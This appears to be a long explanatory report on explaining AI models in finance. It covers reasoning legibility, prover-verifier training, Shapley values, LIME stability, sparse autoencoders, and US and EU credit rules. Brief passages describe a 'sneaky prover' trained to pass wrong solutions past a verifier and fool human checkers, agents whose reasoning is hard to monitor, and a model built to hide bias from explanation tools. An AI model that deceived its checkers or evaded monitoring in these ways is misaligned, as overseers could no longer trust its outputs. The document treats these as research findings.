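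Most reasoning was still readable in late 2025. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade five models' reasoning on difficult problems the models had solved. On a scale where 100% means a person could easily follow all of the reasoning, the models' averages ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%. R1 scored 99.2%, which also makes it less likely that R1 normally produces gibberish. However, Gemini may rate some text as easier to follow than a portfolio manager would.

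More recent models may be reasoning in language that is further from ordinary language. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on misbehaving software agents. The report printed a plain-language translation beside extracts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. Google DeepMind, however, described the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon as legible, though harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

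### The most accurate model came 11th out of 12

Roytburg and colleagues measured the readability of a model's reasoning by whether it helps a weaker model. They took a strong model's reasoning on a problem it had solved, showed a small model the first part and had it finish the problem. They repeated this with different amounts of the reasoning, from the first 2% to all of it, and averaged the small model's accuracy.

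Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 models on mathematics, science and law-school logic problems. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped small models. OpenReasoning-32B ranked second for helpfulness with only 58% accuracy. They found a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness, which hardly changed when they allowed for the length of the reasoning.

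A ranking of different models can't establish that readable reasoning lowers accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B differs from OpenReasoning-32B in its size, its training data and its developer's methods, and any of these could affect both accuracy and readability. Greater ability could also make a model's reasoning less readable. The comparison used only problems that all 12 models had solved, and a very capable model may skip steps on such problems because it doesn't need them. Requiring it to write them out might take more time without making it less accurate.

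The pattern is also based on few models. Kimi-K2-Thinking, joint third for accuracy at 70%, ranked first for helpfulness, while Magistral-Small, at 62%, ranked last. Calculated from only the 12 overall ranks, the correlation is about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. Without OpenAI's two models, it is about +0.27. The negative result may therefore have more to do with how OpenAI trained those two models than with readability.

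How readable a model's reasoning is also depends on the reader. GPT-OSS-120B, second to last in this ranking, scored 99.7% for legibility in Emmons and colleagues' evaluation. Its concise reasoning may suit a capable reader but leave gaps that a small model can't fill. A fund that wants its managers to follow the reasoning should test it with them.

### Training a model to be checked

Testing directly whether readability lowers performance requires training the same model with and without a reward for readability. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with grade-school mathematics. They trained a small "verifier" to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger "helpful prover" earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky prover" earned them for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds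 of solution and repeated the process, so the verifier got better at catching errors and the helpful prover had to write more clearly.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, an OpenAI forum post about the research, reports that people with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Training a model only to be persuasive would therefore be dangerous. If a fund rewarded rationales because its managers accepted them, without checking the trades, it would be training a sneaky prover.

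The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a difference called the legibility tax. This is better evidence of a trade-off than any ranking of different models, but it comes from one training method, older models and school mathematics, so the size of the difference is a poor guide to how much performance a trading model would lose.

The separate translator that Kim and Lee proposed should avoid the tax, unless it makes a mistake rewriting the first model's work. This is a good solution in mathematics, because a valid proof shows the answer is right however the first model found it. A trading rationale can't prove that a share will fall, so even a clear translation would leave the manager wondering what produced the score.

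The prover-verifier method also requires labels showing which answers are correct. A fund would have to use returns as the labels, but a good short position loses money almost as often as it makes money. A verifier trained on a few thousand trades could easily learn to recognize the rationales that happened to precede lucky trades.

Bhambri and colleagues trained models on four kinds of reasoning text: R1's long reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short, structured steps. R1's original reasoning produced the most accurate models. It was also the hardest to interpret in ratings by 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, scoring 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort. The structured steps were significantly easier to interpret, but models trained on them were less accurate.

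The texts differed in more than style, so readability may not explain all of this large difference. The structured steps only classified the question and quoted the relevant fact, while R1's reasoning contained much more for a model to learn from. A fairer test would compare R1's reasoning with a full-length rewrite in clear prose. Bhambri and colleagues recommend training models on whatever works best and showing users something else. That would protect accuracy, but users would be reading a post-hoc explanation.

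### Reading a trading rationale

A manager who receives an odd rationale for a trade learns little about whether the trade is good, because the argument may be sound but unfamiliar, or the model's score for the trade may not depend on it. A sensible rationale is equally weak evidence of why the model chose the trade. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, better-argued portfolios didn't earn reliably higher returns.

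The manager can still use the rationale as a list of claims to check. If it gives the shipping company's debt as $900 million, someone can check that against the accounts, and the Spanish researchers' catalogue of errors suggests that this is worth doing. If the figure is wrong, the fund should correct it and score the company again several times. If the score rises to the middle of the list, the error led to the trade and the fund should drop it. If the score stays low, the trade doesn't depend on that figure, however prominent it was in the text.

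The same method can test a true claim. Suppose the model writes that it dislikes the company because a large loan is due in March. The fund can change only the due date in the prompt, so that the loan is due in five years. If the score barely moves, the loan was probably not the reason, and news that the company has refinanced it shouldn't persuade the fund to close the position. A small change in the score isn't conclusive, because another fact, such as a poor credit rating, may lead the model to the same score. But the test takes a few minutes, costs very little, and gives better evidence about the score than rereading the rationale.

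## How explanation methods are tested

Changing a loan's due date and scoring the company again tests one claim in one explanation. Researchers use the same idea on a larger scale to test the software that lenders use to explain opaque models. The most common software uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the model's inputs. An example with two inputs shows how this division works and why it is hard to test.

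### Dividing a default risk between two warning signs

Suppose the lender's model uses two warning signs: late payments last year (A) and card balances close to their limit (B). It predicts a 10% risk of default for applicants with neither sign, 20% with only A, 30% with only B and 60% with both. Having both signs rather than neither raises the predicted risk by 50 percentage points, and the lender wants to divide those points between A and B.

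The Shapley method adds the signs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes.

| Order | A contributes | B contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 40 points (20% to 60%) |
| B, then A | 30 points (30% to 60%) | 20 points (10% to 30%) |
| Average | 20 points | 30 points |

For a model with M inputs, the formula is:

Shapley value of input i = sum over all sets S of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

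S is any set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and f(S) is the model's prediction from only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

*Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (Brigo, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists four properties of this rule. The values add up to the total. An input that never changes the prediction gets zero, and two inputs that always have the same effect get equal values. If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each input's Shapley value is the sum of its values in those two models. These properties make the division fair, but it can still leave out something the applicant needs to know.

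In this case it leaves out the interaction. A adds 10 points by itself and B adds 20, so without an interaction the applicant's risk would be 40%. The other 20 points appear only when both signs are present, and the Shapley method gives half of them to each. A second model could predict 10% with neither sign, 30% with A, 40% with B and 60% with both. This model has no interaction, but the Shapley method still gives 20 points to A and 30 to B. If the applicant pays down the cards, the first model's prediction falls to 20% and the second's to 30%. A lender that accepts risks up to 25% would then grant the loan under the first model and refuse it under the second, even though both models had the same explanation.

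Real models also have too many inputs for an exact calculation. The 23 inputs in the FICO data form about 8.4 million sets, so SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, usually has to approximate the result. The calculation also requires a definition of "knowing only some inputs", since most models can't run with blanks. A common method is to fill each blank with an average or with another applicant's figure. This can create an applicant who has no credit cards but has card balances close to their limit, so the explanation depends partly on predictions for people who can't exist.

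### Deleting inputs

In a deletion test, researchers remove an input and see how far the prediction moves. In the first loan model, removing A lowers the applicant's risk by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, and removing B lowers it by 40 points, from 60% to 20%. These falls add up to 70 points, 20 more than the combined effect of A and B, because each deletion also removes the whole 20-point interaction.

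A tester who expected the Shapley values to match these falls would find a 10-point error for each sign, even though both calculations are exact. Brigo and colleagues warn that a Shapley value isn't the change in the prediction when a feature is removed. A fairer test uses only the ranking. The tester deletes the highest-ranked inputs and checks whether the prediction moves more than it does after random deletions. Both methods rank B above A here, so the explanation would pass.

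Deletion can miss the importance of inputs that duplicate each other. If the lender records card balances both in dollars and as a share of the limit, the model's output may barely change when either column is deleted, so both will look unimportant. Like SHAP, deletion can also test the model on impossible applicants.

Retraining avoids that second problem. The tester removes a column from the data, trains a new model without it and measures how much accuracy falls. This shows whether the lender needs the column, but not whether the original model used it. The original may depend heavily on card balances even if a new model could be just as accurate by inferring them from other columns.

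### Scrambling the model and nudging the data

Everything a neural network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A tester can erase that learning by replacing the weights with random numbers, then run the explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend on what the original network learned about borrowers. A method that picked out each applicant's largest figures would fail this test. Passing the test doesn't show that a method is accurate, because it could report the wrong inputs for the trained network and different wrong inputs for the randomized one.

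Another test makes small changes to the data. A customer's reported income may be a few percent off because of rounding, and Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, argue that an explanation lacks credibility if errors like this rearrange it, even when the prediction stays the same. Their index adds small random errors to a borrower's figures many times and compares the new explanations with the original:

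index = 1 − (average weighted change in the values) / (weighted size of the original values)

The index can't go below 0, and a score of 1 means that nothing changed. Each input's weight is proportional to one divided by its rank, so the top reason counts twice as much as the second. In the loan example, B gets a weight of 2/3 and A gets 1/3, so the weighted size of the explanation is 26.7. Suppose small errors change B's value from 30 to 24 and A's from 20 to 26. Each value has moved by 6, so the index is 1 − 6/26.7, or about 0.78. The main reason for the refusal has changed from card balances to late payments, even though the index is still fairly high. A lender should therefore also count how often the top reason changes.

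The index was designed for explanations from SHAP or LIME. LIME makes slightly altered copies of one applicant's data, collects the opaque model's predictions for them and fits a simple linear model to those predictions. Văduva and colleagues tested the index on four kinds of tree-based model, using data on loans, customer departures and employee departures, and found that a model's complexity affected how stable its explanations were.

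A stable explanation can still be wrong, since software that gave every applicant the same reasons would get a perfect score for stability. The correct explanation can also change after a small change in the applicant's data, for example when a decision tree treats balances above 80% of the limit differently and an applicant's balance moves from 79% to 81%.

### When two methods agree

SHAP and LIME can make the same mistake, because both methods test the model on artificial applicants. A lender who trusts their reasons more because they agree may therefore be misled. Văduva and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a developer can also deliberately hide a biased model from both methods. The developer trains the model to recognise the artificial applicants and apply a harmless rule to them, while it still applies the biased rule to real people.

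Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the loan example, Shapley values give card balances 30 points and deletion gives them 40, because the two methods measure different things. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) instead compares methods by how clearly they separate the ranks of different inputs. SHAP did better than the other methods on this measure, but a clear ranking may still be wrong.

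### The Heston test

Testing whether an explanation is right requires a problem with a known answer. A readable scorecard provides one, since anyone can look up the points it gives to late payments. But a method that works on a scorecard may fail on a neural network, so Brigo and colleagues trained neural networks on a problem that financial mathematicians already understood well.

The problem concerns options, which give their owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike) on a future date (the maturity). Traders often quote an option's price as an implied volatility, the level of volatility that would justify the price. In the model that Steven Heston published in 1993, volatility itself changes at random:

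change in share price = √v × price × (first random shock)

change in v = κ × (θ − v) × (length of time) + σ × √v × (second random shock)

Here v is the variance, or volatility squared. The model has five parameters: the variance today (v₀), its long-run level (θ), the speed at which it returns to that level (κ), the size of its random swings (σ) and the correlation between the two shocks (ρ).

A bank that uses the model has to find the parameters that fit current option prices, which can be slow. A neural network can learn to do this quickly. Brigo and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of parameters and calculated the implied volatilities of 88 options for each set, covering 11 strikes and eight maturities from 0.1 to two years. They trained two kinds of network to infer the five parameters from the 88 volatilities: a fully connected network and a convolutional network, a design more often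 used for images. They kept 1,500 cases for testing.

Financial theory suggests which options each parameter should depend on. Today's variance should depend on short-dated options with strikes near the current share price. The correlation and the size of the swings should depend on options with strikes far from that price, mainly at short maturities, and the long-run level should depend on long-dated options. A good explanation method should find roughly this pattern.

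LIME's explanations were inconsistent. In one test case, the two networks made similar estimates of κ, 6.47 and 6.28. LIME attributed the plain network's estimate mostly to long-dated options, but for the convolutional network it ranked an option with a maturity of only 0.3 years as most important. When its results were averaged over all 1,500 cases, the important options were scattered with no clear pattern. LIME could also explain the same prediction differently each time it ran. Brigo and colleagues attributed this to its random seed combined with a highly nonlinear relationship. Neighbouring options probably added to the instability, because their volatilities are so similar that LIME can move importance from one to the next and still fit about as well.

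The researchers also tried DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which trace the output back through the network one layer at a time. Neither method depends on random sampling, but the results still didn't match financial intuition. Brigo describes the local methods' explanations as often "unstable or financially unintuitive" in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (2026), an account of the journal version by its publisher, KeAi.

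Shapley values came much closer to the theory. They showed that the plain network estimated today's variance from short-dated options near the current price, as expected, while the convolutional network also used longer maturities. This difference apparently reflected a real weakness in the convolutional network, which had an average error of 6.5% on this parameter, compared with 1.1% for the plain network.

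Brigo and colleagues conclude that global methods such as Shapley values beat local ones, which approximate the network around a single case. But the comparison wasn't quite like for like, because they calculated Shapley values for each parameter separately and mostly applied the other methods to all five at once. When they combined the Shapley values for all five, the plain network's most important inputs were short-dated options, not necessarily ones with strikes near the current price. Layer-wise relevance propagation had given a similar result. Some of the advantage of Shapley values may therefore come from analysing each parameter separately.

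The known answer was also an expectation about which options should matter, not a calculation of which ones the network used. The 88 volatilities overlap so much that a network could be accurate while relying on unexpected ones. Brigo and colleagues blamed LIME when it contradicted the theory, but they blamed the convolutional network when its Shapley values did. That network's larger errors give some support to blaming it. A stricter test would use a function simple enough to calculate every true attribution.

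### Credit data with few defaults

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020), a paper written partly by staff of the credit-information company CRIF, notes that repeating LIME under the same conditions can produce different explanations. It proposes two indices for measuring this instability and tries them on credit data.

SHAP's explanations can also change when a lender retrains its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared how SHAP ranked the inputs of different XGBoost models built on Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest inputs tended to keep their ranks, while those in the middle often changed places. One or two strong reasons given to an applicant are therefore probably more reliable than a list of four. However, these ranks describe all customers together, and the reasons for one person's refusal could be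 more or less stable.

LIME and SHAP explanations become less stable when defaults are rare. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024) showed this in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets* by progressively reducing the share of defaults in British mortgage data from 2016 to 2020, and found similar results in two public datasets. One likely reason is that a lender with 10,000 mortgages and a 1% default rate has only 100 defaults to learn from, so a handful of unusual borrowers can change what the model learns. Around half the borrowers in the FICO data defaulted, so an explanation method that looks stable there may be much less stable on ordinary mortgages.

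Because defaults are rare, lenders often add artificial defaulters to the training data, made by blending real ones. Văduva and colleagues found that this affects both the predictions and the stability of the explanations. Some lenders also train models to minimise the money lost on each loan instead of the number of mistakes. Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, point out that researchers had not examined how this affects explanations. A lender that makes either change should test its explanations again.

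Explanations can also change over time. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) compared SHAP results from different years. Their cosine similarity was at least 0.991 out of 1, but that measure depends mostly on the few most influential inputs. A rank-based measure fell as low as 0.758, which means that about one pair of inputs in eight had swapped order. Income and employment became more influential in downturns, while the credit score became less so. The explanations may accurately reflect a real change, which a lender that demanded the same reasons every year would miss.

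### Whether people can use the explanation

An accurate explanation is of little use to a loan officer who misreads it, so researchers also test explanations on people. They can ask people to predict what the model will do, catch its errors, or make a decision with its help.

FICO's contest included a prediction test. A high score shows that the explanations carry information about the model's outputs, but that information might be in the wrong place, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example of highlighted punctuation marks.

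Testing whether analysts catch a model's errors is closer to their actual work. A fund could feed its model a share price that ignores a stock split, then compare how many analysts notice the error with and without an explanation. It should also count the sound predictions they reject, since an analyst who rejects every prediction will catch every error.

A decision test needs results from people who see only the prediction, people who also see the explanation, and the model by itself. Without the model's own results, a lender could find that explanations help its staff and overlook that the model does better alone.

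In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a decision test on language models' written reasoning. They gave 559 people in the United States an AI assistant and ten logic questions of the kind used for law-school admission. They chose five questions the assistant answered correctly and five it got wrong, so anyone who copied all its answers would score five.

| | Answer only | Answer and summary of reasoning | Full reasoning, then answer |
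|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of ten | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Seeing the reasoning didn't improve people's answers, although the researchers had predicted it would. The fairest comparison is between the first two groups, who both used GPT-5. The summary raised trust but not accuracy, and the small increase in overestimation could be due to chance.

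People who saw the full reasoning did clearly worse, but its length may not be the cause, because their group differed in other ways. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so this group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. They also had to press a button to see the model's answer.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in every group. People were more confident in a right answer than in one of their own wrong answers only 56–59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Those who said they monitored their own thinking more carefully overestimated their scores slightly more. If loan officers are similar, a lender can't rely on their opinions to learn whether explanations help.

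These participants were members of the public, and a lender wouldn't use a model that was wrong half the time. Loan officers know more about loans than the participants knew about logic questions, and they may be more used to approving whatever the software suggests. A lender can test how reasons affect its own staff by giving them old applications with known outcomes, attaching reasons to a random half and planting errors in a few. It should also record the time taken. The group with summaries needed 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the group with answers only, although the summary group also had extra questions to answer.

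### Looking inside a language model at Barclays

The tests so far treat the model as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which internal computations produce an output. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) applied it to financial text. Tatsat and Shater are quantitative analysts at Barclays but wrote in a personal capacity. Risk.net published their work as a technical paper in September 2026.

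When a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and one number can play a part in several unrelated concepts. Tatsat and Shater separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the list as a much longer list of "features", most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

h = ReLU(W₁ × x + b)

x′ = W₂ × h

Here x is the original list, h is the list of features and x′ is the reconstruction. W₁, W₂ and b are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises:

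‖x − x′‖² + α × (sum of the features)

The first part keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. If this works, each feature stands for one concept. Another AI model can then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they artificially increased a feature labelled as credit risk in Google's Gemma-2B. The model rated financial sentences on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, both before and after the change. Human readers had judged more than 1,400 of the sentences very positive. Gemma labelled 654 of these correctly before the change and 953 after it. It also made fewer mistakes on neutral sentences after the change.

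So the feature does affect the model's answers, which observing its activations alone couldn't have shown. It is less clear that the feature's meaning produced the improvement. Increasing an unrelated feature by the same amount would have helped test this. Also, the human readers judged each sentence by what it implied about a company's financial health or ability to repay debt, while the prompt asked Gemma only for the sentiment. A prompt that mentioned debt might have improved the answers just as much.

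The other applications have less behind them.

| Use | What Tatsat and Shater did | What is still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting share prices | Fed features from news headlines into a decision tree, which relied on financial terms, ticker symbols and place names | Accuracy on new data, and returns after costs |
| Flagging biased loan notes | Found more bias-related activity in three biased sentences (36–41%) than in two neutral ones (25–28%) | Real loan files, since the sentences were invented |
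| Catching unreliable answers | Had the model look up documents when finance features made up less than 20% of its activity | How often the alarm is right, since the paper shows one question and chose the 20% for illustration |

The tree's use of ticker symbols is a warning sign because the tree may only have learned which companies happened to rise during those years. The alarm for unreliable answers has a more basic problem. Active finance features suggest that the model is processing financial text, whether or not that text is true. In the paper's example, a question about the deadline for a regulatory filing, the model gave the general deadline of four business days before the lookup. The lookup added detail and a source but didn't correct a mistake.

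Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that finance has no benchmarks with known answers for this kind of work and that the methods are hard to apply to much larger models. In *Beyond the black box*, Bochman (2026) reports from Tatsat's April 2026 talk that the methods suit models with public weights and may cover only a few layers. Results outside finance are also discouraging. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams mapping the same model's features got different results, and uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

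Researchers may not always need an autoencoder to interpret a model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire now estimates that about 70% of the neurons he sampled from an older language model have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of a model this way. This worries a fund too, because an unmapped part of the model could be the part that scored the shipping company.

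### Measuring what a requirement costs

None of these tests measures how much performance a fund gives up by requiring explanations. To find out, the fund should run the same model on the same data with and without the requirement, and change nothing else.

If a firm wants a language model to give three sentences of reasons before each score, it could compare that prompt with one that asks only for the score. A third prompt, which asks for the reasons after the score, would show how much of any difference comes from the instruction itself. If the firm instead requires a readable model, only the kind of model should change, so the people who build it need the same data and as much time to prepare the data as those who build the opaque one. The test dates should fall after the language model's training data ends.

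Before it looks at any results, the fund should choose its smallest effect of interest, the smallest loss that would change its decision. Chen and Wang did this in their trading test, and Fernandes and colleagues used it to decide how many people to recruit. Suppose the fund's information coefficient is 0.02 and it would drop the requirement if that fell by 0.005, a quarter of its forecasting skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss that size, it needs:

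days = (2.8 × standard deviation of the daily gap / smallest effect of interest)²

The gap is the difference between the two versions' coefficients on the same day. Part of it comes from the market and part from randomness in the model's replies. If the market part has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the random part 0.04, then averaging several runs of each version gives:

standard deviation of the gap = √(0.03² + 0.04² / number of runs)

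| Runs of each version per day | Standard deviation of the gap | Trading days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 784 |
| 3 | 0.038 | about 450 |
| 10 | 0.033 | about 330 |
| Unlimited | 0.030 | about 280 |

Three runs a day would save the fund more than a year. Going beyond ten hardly helps, because extra runs don't reduce the noise from the market. The fund can estimate its own two figures from a short pilot.

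A firm should also run each version through its full trading process and compare returns after costs, because a worse forecast may not change a trade. *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a strategy that buys whenever the forecast is positive, which makes the same trade at 4% as at 2%. In other cases, small changes have large effects. Deza, Travers and colleagues cut a strategy's return from 21.3% to 7.7% by altering a model's inputs within their historical ranges. Returns are too noisy to settle the question in a year or two, but the comparison can reveal that one version trades twice as often.

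If people review the model's reasons, the fund should record every trade the model proposes before anyone rejects it, and track how the rejected ones would have performed. It can then separate the effect of asking for reasons from the effect of reviewers rejecting trades. The calculation should include both the reviewers' salaries and the losses they prevent.

At the end, the fund or lender should compare the whole confidence interval with the smallest effect it decided would matter. Suppose the hypothetical lender would accept a loss of up to 0.005 in the area under the ROC curve for a readable model. If the interval for the loss runs from 0.0005 to 0.004, the readable model is almost certainly less accurate, but by less than the lender cares about, so it can keep the model. If the interval runs from 0.006 to 0.010, the loss is too large. If it runs from −0.001 to 0.009, the difference isn't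 statistically significant, but the loss could still exceed 0.005, so the lender needs to test the models on more loans before it can decide.

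## What lenders, funds and supervisors need an explanation for

Firms mostly want explanations for four purposes, and how much accuracy they should give up for an explanation depends on its purpose.

| Purpose | Question | What the explanation has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Telling an applicant why a lender refused credit | What counted against me? | The factors behind one decision |
| Validating a model | Where will it go wrong? | How the model behaves in general, including on unusual cases |
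| Finding a fault during losses | Is the model broken or unlucky? | What produced today's positions, within hours |
| Reassuring investors | Should I stay? | What the strategy bets on, and when it should lose |

Suppose explaining its trades lowers the hypothetical fund's return by half a percentage point a year. Suppose also that the fund has a bad loss one year in five, and that investors who don't understand the strategy then leave and miss a 4% recovery. Leaving costs them an average of 0.8 percentage points a year, so an explanation that persuades them to stay is worth the half point, but only if the recovery comes. If the strategy has stopped working, a plausible but unfaithful explanation keeps investors in a fund they should leave.

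### Twenty interviews

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people who build, use or oversee AI at banks, AI vendors, consultancies and similar firms. Each ranked accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, then defended the ranking. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites for using a system at all. They said ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would adopt it, while cost and speed limited what was practical.

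One developer built a model that chose customers for credit cards using unusual data, such as how often they logged in to the bank's app. He showed the business team charts of Shapley values, but the team was used to regression coefficients and couldn't follow the charts. So he sorted the inputs by hand according to whether their effect was linear, inverse or complex. The bank used the model, and its card base grew by 40%. The explanation didn't change the model's predictions, but the bank might never have used the model without it. Nobody compared the model with a readable one, which might have produced the same growth.

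Another participant uses language models to turn Shapley values into ordinary prose. A third, who checks such prose by hand, warned that it may have little to do with the input.

Interviews like these can show why staff reject a model and what they ask about it, but measuring how much accuracy a firm loses by requiring explanations means comparing two models on the same data. The rankings are also hard to interpret. One participant put compliance first because it was "a given anyhow", while another put it last because her prototype already restricted what information it could use. Evite and colleagues ran no statistics on the rankings for this sort of reason. They also warn that interviews may miss abandoned projects, and a good model that a bank dropped because nobody could explain it is the kind of loss in dispute. Most participants worked in Europe, and none worked for a fund or asset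 manager.

People can also be wrong about the rules, and a bank that wrongly believes opaque models are banned gives up as much accuracy as it would under a real ban. Two participants from one bank said that European banking authorities don't allow opaque models in decision-making. The rules seem less strict than that. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, reports that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate how much capital it must hold against bad loans.

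### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must either tell refused applicants the main reasons or say they can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must name the age of the applicant's car if that was a main reason, even if the applicant can't see why it matters. The lender doesn't have to say how or why the factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. It can choose how many reasons to give, though the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

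In the terms used earlier, the rule requires faithfulness, not plausibility. It doesn't require an interpretable model, but a lender with an opaque one needs a post-hoc explanation accurate enough to identify the main factors. That is hard to achieve when attributions can change from one run to the next.

The CFPB gives two example methods for choosing the reasons, both designed for scorecards. Suppose the lender's scorecard has a pass mark of 60 and an applicant scores 45.

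| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Card balances | 15 | 18 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 13 | 18 |

The first method compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and the biggest shortfall is 10 points for late payments. The second compares the applicant with everyone, and the biggest shortfall is 15 points for card balances. Both methods comply, so even a scorecard that anyone can read has no single correct main reason. A lender that uses SHAP must also choose whom to compare the applicant with.

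In 2020 the CFPB acknowledged that these examples date from 1982 and might not clearly fit AI models, according to Reg Report's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020). It also wanted to explore how accurate explanation methods were for complex models. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, a 2022 CFPB circular confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular among dozens of documents withdrawn in May 2025.

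The withdrawal removed a commentary on the rule but left the rule in place. A revision of the same regulation took effect in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notices. The regulation no longer covers disparate impact, which is when a policy disadvantages one group without singling it out. Lenders now have less reason under this regulation to use explanations to search their models for inputs that have that effect.

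An applicant might get more from a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the decision. In an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the lender tells an applicant that it would have approved the mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower. American law doesn't require counterfactuals, but a lender can check one exactly, even for an opaque model, by rerunning the application with the lower debt. Finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision can take a lot of computation for a large model, as one of the interviewed developers pointed out, and the lender may have replaced the model by the time the applicant returns.

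Reasons also let applicants correct mistakes. If a bank wrongly reported a late payment, the lender's data look normal and every internal test may pass, so the applicant may be the only person who knows about the error.

### The 2026 guidance on model risk

In April 2026 three American banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on checking models. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* suggests that banks assess a model's design, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, a bank can use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". An explanation is therefore only one way to provide the evidence of control that the guidance calls for. The guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just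 for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

Benchmarking an opaque model against a readable one can partly replace an explanation. If the lender's opaque model and a readable scorecard disagree about 3,000 of 100,000 applicants, its staff can study those 3,000. But two models trained on the same misleading records will agree with each other and both be wrong. The pneumonia models had this problem, and researchers found it only through a readable rule.

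The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, the regulator of national banks, says these models are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers boosted trees but not language models, which are usually harder to explain. Banks must decide for themselves how to control the excluded systems. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and said the regulators would soon ask for information about how banks use AI.

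This exclusion doesn't affect the duty to give reasons. A bank that let a language model refuse loans would still have to name the factors the model actually used. The bank couldn't safely copy them from the model's written reasoning, which often leaves out factors that changed the answer.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, according to the trade body Leaseurope. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act so that its main requirements for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. One article of the Act covers transparency towards the firms that use high-risk systems, and another gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Neither article stops a lender from using an opaque model if the lender can explain the decisions and show that it has the system under control.

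The new requirements cover lenders' systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. A lender could install an opaque model in November 2027 and avoid the requirements by not changing its design significantly. This could encourage lenders to keep models that no longer fit borrowers' behaviour. European data-protection law already gives people some rights over automated decisions, including the right to contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

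### Allowing a model that is harder to explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on model risk from several countries and found it a poor fit for complex AI. Regulators expect banks to examine riskier models more closely, and a model that nobody can explain usually counts as riskier, so banks have to explain the most about the models that are hardest to explain. Requiring explainable results can also exclude better predictions. Under European rules, the estimates a bank uses for its capital should be "plausible and intuitive", but Dutch supervisors have noted that an unintuitive result is sometimes more accurate. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires banks to treat a model bought from an outside supplier as unfit for purpose if they don't fully understand it.

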